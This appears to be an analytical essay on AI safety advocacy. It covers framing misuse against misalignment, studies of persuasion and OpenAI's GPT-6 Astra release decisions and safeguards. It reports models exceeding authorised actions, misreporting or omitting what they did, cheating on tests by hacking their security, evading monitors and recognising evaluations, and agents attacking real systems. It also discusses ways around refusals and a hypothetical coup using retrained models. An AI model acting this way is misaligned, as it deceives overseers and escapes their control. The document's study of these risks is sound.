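An advocate can add more by explaining the risk her listener understands less. The senator hears about terrorists from the police and the security services, but perhaps nobody has told him why a system might pursue a goal that its developer never gave it. At the Harvard talk, people new to the subject raised their estimates of existential risk more than people who already knew it well.

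A group of state lawmakers took this approach in September 2026. They had led the work on what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they warned that much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers can't reliably prevent models from "going rogue". They asked the leading companies to cooperate until research on alignment and safety had caught up.

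Opening like this can sound like science fiction, and a listener who dismisses the story may dismiss the advocate too. The opinion research firm Engagious saw this happen in July and August 2026, when it ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

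In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a plain account of what had happened at Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them. But Engagious also acknowledged in the new script that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and replaced a weak argument elsewhere in it, so those changes may have contributed to the reaction. Engagious doesn't state how many people took part.

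The tests support using a real case to explain misalignment, but they don't support opening with it. Engagious' script began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, and only then turned to Hugging Face. It then warned both that people could cause catastrophes with AI and that AI could threaten people by itself, so the tests can't show which warning worked better.

Advocates also have to tell the story accurately. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out their scores. If an advocate implies that they set out to hurt people, a senator who later reads the investigators' report will have good reason to doubt her.

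### What machine-learning researchers found compelling

Researchers are a different audience from senators, and they have objected to arguments about misalignment for different reasons. In 2022 Gates, who had interviewed the 97 researchers, and Collin Burns ran a pilot study of which introductions to AI safety appealed to them. For Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, about 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS and two other machine-learning conferences went through the same eight readings and talks. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the ratings gave this order:

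1. Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI"
2. Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI"
3. Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns"
4. John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment"
5. Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment"
7. Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning"
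8. Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI"

Gates and Bowman ranked about equally, as did Schulman and Russell. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from other AI researchers. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were the three lowest ranked, though Gates and Burns noted that people already committed to AI safety tend to like them.

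With so few participants, small differences in the ranking could easily be chance, such as the gap between Steinhardt's average liking score of 5.7 and Gates's 5.4. Fatigue doesn't explain the overall order well, because participants reached Carlsmith fourth and Gates's talk second to last. Participants also knew who had written what, so some may have been kind to Gates, who was running the study and had not yet paid them. Gates, however, thought they seemed happy to criticise.

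A bigger problem is that Gates and Burns didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind. Several people raised this in the LessWrong discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. One pointed out that Steinhardt's posts are easy to agree with because they barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. They guessed that most researchers would read the posts and carry on as before, while those who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a field of research. If so, an advocate who chooses the reading that researchers like best may choose one that omits her argument.

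None of the eight was mainly about misuse, so the study can't show whether researchers would have preferred that subject. Still, the comments suggest that advocates should present misalignment to them by having another researcher describe a technical problem and show the evidence. This is easier now than in 2022, because researchers can study incidents in which agents attacked real systems.

### Presenting both as results of unsafe development

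An advocate can avoid ranking the risks by describing what they have in common. Competition pushes companies to release systems before they understand them. A criminal can then find a use the company didn't foresee, and the system can do something nobody asked for. More time for testing might prevent both.

The "pause letter" of March 2023 came close to this. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, called on AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The copy on Longterm Wiki lists propaganda, job losses, machines that might replace people and loss of control of civilisation. The letter blamed a race between labs to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control.

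To find out why people had signed the letter, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 for *Why They're Worried* (2023). A large majority didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about, and hardly any had signed in the hope of an actual six-month pause.

The signatories who replied had a wide range of worries, but all of them thought AI development was moving too fast. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who "disagreed with almost every line", feared a surge in convincing phishing emails. Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT, was most worried about countries using AI as a weapon. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried most about existential risk, while Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, objected to companies releasing products they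 don't understand.

Struckman and Kupiec's paper was coursework without peer review, and about three-quarters of the people they emailed didn't contribute, so it reveals little about the letter's more than 50,000 signatories. But it does show that people who fear misuse and people who fear misalignment can support the same request, and that a signature is weak evidence that the signer agrees with a letter about the main risk. An advocate who cited Vardi's name as support for a warning about extinction would mislead her audience.

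A more basic flaw in the combined message is that the two risks don't always share a cause. Blaming unsafe development leaves out the bad principal problem, which slow and careful development would not solve.

Others object that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of harms that are already happening. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how the pause letter exposed a conflict between people concerned with existing social harms and people concerned with uncontrollable AI. Some in the first group accused the second of hijacking the conversation and diverting money and regulators' attention from problems such as discrimination.

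*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested part of this accusation with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

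In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Gilardi argued that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues more broadly that one worry about AI usually adds to another. The experiments support this for the public's concern, but a foundation still has to divide a fixed budget, and a parliament has limited time for debate. "Immediate harm" is also not the same as misuse, because it includes bias and lost jobs, which are mostly unintended. The study therefore gives advocates good reason to think they can mention misalignment without making people care less about misinformation, but it didn't test whether doing so reduces fear of engineered viruses.

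### Asking for measures without naming a cause

People who disagree about the danger may still support the same measures. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which American voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation by 78 to 14 per cent. Participants in Engagious' first round supported all six proposed measures, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general.

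The best-known warning about AI risk that doesn't name a cause is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Because it didn't specify how AI might cause extinction, those who feared people using AI to engineer viruses and those who feared a misaligned superintelligence could both sign it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

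But the statement didn't ask for any particular measure, so a politician could agree with it and do nothing. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that critics also complained that people who warn of extinction don't explain how it would happen. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the statement the most successful attempt so far to get public attention for AI risk, yet they found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when searches about AI and suicide surged. Searches are a poor measure of political support, but they suggest that the attention didn't lead many people to look into solutions.

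"Pacing the Frontier", which employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to stop or pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A copy of the signatures from that day, in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories.

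The statement warns that AI capabilities may grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. It also cites competition as a cause, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a situation where no lab can risk slowing down alone. But the signatories wanted time to address "emerging risks", a phrase that covers both misuse and misalignment. Only 70 of the people who signed on the first day left a public comment, so most of their motives are as unclear as those behind the pause letter.

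A request like this may win broad support at first and lose it when officials have to work out the details. Suppose a government has built the tools for slowing AI development and must decide when to use them. People who fear misuse would want to act when a model can help an amateur make a virus, while people who fear misalignment would want to act when a model deceives its testers, even if it couldn't help anyone make one. Supporters who never discussed their reasons will discover this disagreement late, when a company that opposes the measure can exploit it.

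Leaving out the cause works better in a petition than in a conversation, because the senator will probably ask why the tests are necessary, and the advocate will have to give a reason.

### May an advocate lead with the risk she fears less?

Suppose an advocate wants a senator to support an AI safety bill. She thinks misalignment is the greater danger but expects him to respond better to a warning about terrorism. If she believes that terrorists might misuse AI, she can honestly tell him so, but she would be lying if she said that terrorism was her main reason for supporting the bill. It is harder to judge whether she is being honest if she says only true things about terrorism and never mentions misalignment, knowing that he will take terrorism to be her whole case.

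People in the LessWrong discussion of Gates and Burns's study disagreed about a similar question. One suggested starting with ideas that fit a researcher's existing views, to make the researcher more open to arguments about existential risk months later. Another found this frightening because the technique would work just as well for false conclusions. The first replied that he had never proposed saying anything untrue, and that he would be happy for people who dismiss existential risk to use the same approach on him.

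This is a good defence of putting the easier argument first, but it works only if the harder argument follows. A researcher who eventually hears the case for existential risk can reject it, but a senator who hears only about terrorists doesn't know that the advocate's main argument is a different one, so he can't judge it.

She also shouldn't count on keeping it from him. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* openly recommends campaigning on harms closer to home because "narrow harms open wide doors". The paper doesn't propose deception, and it aims to leave the public better informed about the larger risks too. But a lobbyist who wanted to portray concern about children or terrorists as a front for something else could quote that line to the senator.

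Even a modest loss of trust could cancel out what an advocate gains by not mentioning that her main worry is misalignment. Suppose she could win over 60 of 100 legislators by talking only about misuse, but 45 if she also explained that worry. If more than 15 of the 60 withdrew their support on finding out, she would have done better to tell them. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They also leave out the harm to other advocates, whose warnings those legislators may then trust less, even sincere ones about terrorism.

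The Engagious tests suggest that being candid may hurt her case less than she expects. If people support specific measures whether or not they fear a catastrophe, the senator doesn't have to share her main worry to vote for the bill. She could talk about terrorists for ten minutes, then tell him that she worries even more about systems nobody can control, but that the bill would be worth passing even if she is wrong. Some politicians will respond to the harder argument. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, ControlAI, a campaign group that warns openly about extinction, needed only three people to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly.

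An organisation can also honestly send someone who really does worry most about misuse. The same standard applies in reverse to an advocate who mainly fears dictators but tells the Hugging Face story because it holds people's attention. She can use the story to show what AI agents can do, as long as she also explains whom she expects to give them orders.

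## Which safeguards answer which risk: two OpenAI release decisions

Once the advocate has persuaded the senator that powerful AI models need a law, the senator will want to know what the law should require. That depends partly on which risk he wants to reduce.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its strongest hacking functions to selected testers, mainly to prevent misuse. Later that month it cancelled the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its task.

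### GPT-6 Astra: a release with limits

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which rates models' dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. During a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

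A model like this could do severe harm if a malicious person uses it or if it acts without authorisation. The limit on access mainly addresses malicious users. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

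An attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI also uses software to look for signs of abuse, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

The release responded to misalignment as well as misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, describes protections against harmful hacking "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". A monitoring system checks the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can stop work that looks unauthorised. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the security systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

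An outside test was less reassuring. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found Astra more likely than Sol, in simulations, to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software or suppliers they trust. Both results can be right, because a model can behave better than its predecessor in one situation and worse in another. *Safety overview* also acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to.

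### GPT-6.1 Astra: no public release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October. Rai (2026) describes two main problems in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model tended to go beyond what testers had authorised without checking with them, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had done.

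Limits on hacking functions would not fix either problem. Suppose an accountant asks the model to check last month's invoices. It checks them, pays three suppliers without asking, and reports only that the invoices match. The accountant would have passed any identity check, and she asked for nothing harmful.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off behind the decision. Mint reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that works harder to finish a task may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

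### What OpenAI has released since

On 5 November OpenAI introduced a security model for trusted defenders. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Vetting the users reduces misuse, and training the model to stay within scope reduces misalignment.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new model managed to run its own code on a target computer in 53.5 per cent of attempts to exploit recent browser flaws, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default limits on hacking help. It acknowledged that this blocks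 some legitimate research, and that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

Its record on misalignment is harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception". According to the company's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A similar fault was one of the reasons OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. The summary compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, so it doesn't show how far OpenAI had fixed that fault before releasing GPT-6.2.

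### Eight safeguards and the risks they reduce

OpenAI already screens users through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, individuals verify their identity online, companies can request access for a team, and researchers who need the fewest restrictions apply for an invitation-only tier. The table sorts user screening and seven other safeguards by the risk they reduce. A model's weights, in the fourth row, are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and retrain the model.

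| Safeguard | Helps against | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User screening | Misuse | It keeps the strongest tools from people who fail the checks, but an honest user's agent can still exceed its task |
| Refusal training | Misuse | It stops the model from meeting a harmful request, but a misaligned system can do harm without one |
| Restricted access | Both | A few testers include fewer possible attackers than the whole public, and withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also spared users its unauthorised actions |
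| Security of model weights | Both | A thief could retrain a stolen model to drop its refusals, and a misaligned model could try to copy itself elsewhere |
| Alignment research | Misalignment | It helps developers build systems that do what they intend, though a malicious owner also benefits from an obedient system |
| Pre-release testing | Both | OpenAI's tests revealed both Astra's hacking skill and GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of exceeding its task |
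| Incident reporting | Both | Others can learn from an attack whether a person or an AI system started it |
| Outside audit | Both | Auditors can check for dangerous skills and for bad behaviour that the developer's own tests miss |

A safeguard that helps against both risks may work better against one of them. Testing is probably better at measuring what a model can do than what it will do, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. A model could also hide its abilities, but a tester who sees it break into a secure browser knows it has that ability.

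### How obedience can help a misuser

Alignment research is the one safeguard in the table that could plausibly make the other risk worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this argument about AGI, and it can be followed with an invented general who is planning a coup:

1. The general needs a system that carries out his instructions reliably over many steps. A system with goals of its own might abandon the plan halfway.
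2. Alignment techniques provide that reliability. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers to make them more helpful and honest, and the general wants a helpful and honest adviser too.
3. The techniques work for bad goals as well as good ones. Someone with enough access can use them to replace a model's goals, and with current models a little extra training is often enough to undo earlier safety training.
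4. The general might get that access by forcing the developer's staff to help him, or by stealing the weights.
5. Better alignment techniques can therefore make a catastrophe through misuse more likely, even if they make a takeover by the AI system less likely.

An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 illustrates the second step. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* recounts that OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to be harmless. A tester found that the helpful version tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but it shows that making a model more helpful can also make it more dangerous.

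But training a model to be harmless is also an alignment technique, and it reduces misuse by ordinary customers. So the argument applies much more strongly to people who control a model's training than to people who only send it requests. The argument also shows why GPT-6 Cyber needs user screening. Training the model to stay within its scope protects a hospital that has hired an honest security tester, but if a criminal sets the scope, the same training keeps the model working on the criminal's targets.

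### Why the trade-off isn't inevitable

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think alignment must increase misuse. Its effect depends first on whose goals the system follows. A system aligned with everyone's interests would not help the general, because his victims' interests would count too. They doubt this protection would last in practice, since someone could retrain the system to serve a smaller group.

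Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power itself but not controllable enough for people to use in a long and complicated coup. A partially aligned system could also pose both misuse and misalignment risks if it were obedient enough to help with one devastating attack but still liable to turn against everyone later.

Much also depends on whether the system's goals change with its owner's. If its goals are fixed and it firmly resists misuse, the general can't simply order it to support him. But if the developers chose those goals badly, they may be unable to correct them, which brings back the danger of misalignment. Safety researchers often want AI systems to accept correction for this reason, but that also makes the systems easier to repurpose.

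Some technical work may avoid the problem. Robustness researchers try to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs. AI control researchers look for ways to prevent harm even if a system is misaligned, such as the monitoring OpenAI uses with Astra. Neither kind of work has to give the general finer control over the system's goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung emphasize social measures even more, because most of these reduce one risk without increasing the other. They mention slowing the race between companies, independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability and checks on customers. But the timing of such measures matters more for misalignment. Police can still catch someone who misuses a released model, whereas institutions could do little about a misaligned system that was already powerful enough to take over.

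The argument is explicitly speculative and concerns future systems. Astra is weak evidence against a trade-off in current models, since it was better than Sol at both refusing attackers and respecting limits in OpenAI's tests. That result isn't evidence about the general, who would retrain the model instead of trying to trick it.

### Where the next billion would do most good

A foundation might divide its AI safety money according to what experts fear. Among the Delphi panel's top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks accounted for 26.8 per cent and misalignment for an assumed 13 per cent. If the foundation split its money between the two in the same proportion, about two-thirds would go to weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 ÷ 39.8).

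The panel estimated that precautions would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 9 percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks and by 8 for misalignment, a much smaller gap. Dividing the money in proportion to these reductions would give weapons and cyberattacks only 53 per cent (9 ÷ 17), so stated concern is a poor guide to where effort helps.

The foundation also needs to compare what the reductions cost. Suppose the 9-point reduction in the risk from weapons and cyberattacks costs six billion dollars, and the 8-point reduction in the risk from misalignment costs four billion. Each billion would remove 1.5 points from the first risk or 2 points from the second, so the foundation would reduce more risk per dollar by spending on misalignment, even though fewer experts fear it most. Given these reductions, the same is true whenever precautions against misalignment cost less than eight-ninths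 as much as those against weapons and cyberattacks.

Existing effort matters because the first billion usually pays for the most effective measures. In this invented example, each programme costs four billion:

| Spending | Points removed: weapons and cyberattacks | Points removed: misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| First billion | 4 | 4 |
| Second billion | 2.5 | 2 |
| Third billion | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth billion | 1 | 0.5 |
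| Total | 9 | 8 |

If AI companies are going to spend the first two billion on misalignment anyway, the foundation's billion will remove only 1.5 points there, compared with 4 points if it goes to weapons and cyberattacks. Companies have a commercial reason to spend that money, because alignment makes their products more useful. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* therefore advises governments and foundations to choose the alignment work that most reduces large-scale risk relative to how much it improves the product, since companies are more likely to neglect that work. The same reasoning could favour spending on misalignment if governments already fund the best measures against bioweapons and cyberattacks. Several of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 also based their priorities on what was being neglected.

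The foundation may not have to choose between the risks, because most of the safeguards in the earlier table help against both. Suppose a billion spent on outside audits removes 1.5 points from each risk, or about 3 points in total. That is more than the second billion removes in either column, but someone who counted only one risk would think audits were the worse choice.

These sums don't account for how bad each catastrophe would be, so someone who expects misalignment to kill far more people than an AI-assisted attack should give more weight to each point of misalignment risk.

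### Who controls the restricted models?

Protecting against misuse often means withholding something, such as a hacking function, a model's weights or a research result. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* recommends limits on open-sourcing the most powerful models, and suggests sharing some alignment findings only with groups that work on reducing risk. But someone still has whatever is withheld, so a policy that puts misuse first can favour secrecy and leave a few companies with much more power.

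Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced hacking functions, and that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore decides which organisations get the best protection first and can profit from that decision. A small hospital outside the group may have the same software flaws as a bank inside it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the release with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model, so OpenAI isn't the only company making such choices.

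User screening also does little about the people who run the company. Screening that stops a thousand fraudsters but leaves one group with unmatched hacking tools could reduce everyday misuse while making an AI-enabled human takeover more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that concentrating powerful AI in a few hands increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, and that open weights help independent researchers study alignment. Secrecy can therefore make both misuse and misalignment harder to manage.

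Defenders of restrictions can reply that full openness would be more dangerous. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a Guardian report, describes an AISI test of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model had to obtain an administrator's password in a simulated company network, and it succeeded in all 12 attempts at an average cost of about $168. The network was simpler than a real one and had no security team, so real attacks might be harder. But if OpenAI published the weights, skilled attackers could remove the safeguards, and the company couldn't take the model back.

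Restrictions can also be temporary. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a small pilot and in April began expanding it to what it described as thousands of verified defenders and hundreds of teams. If defenders get a tool before the public does, they have time to fix flaws before criminals can use the tool to find them.

This is a good argument for delaying access to dangerous functions, but it doesn't show that the developer alone should decide who gets access. A law could set the conditions and let rejected applicants appeal. Outside auditors could check how the company uses its own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, but testing a model's behaviour doesn't check what the company's leaders may order it to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety evaluations to cover misuse by designers as well as users, and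 companies to disclose how they balance their own interests against other people's.

A government that controlled access would also gain power, which would worry anyone who fears rulers with obedient AI. Dividing control between a regulator, independent auditors and the courts would make it harder for any one of them to abuse that power. Policies that prioritize misalignment need similar checks. If only the most cautious companies may train powerful models, those companies gain power too. And when a developer withholds a deceptive model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, independent researchers can study it only with the developer's permission.
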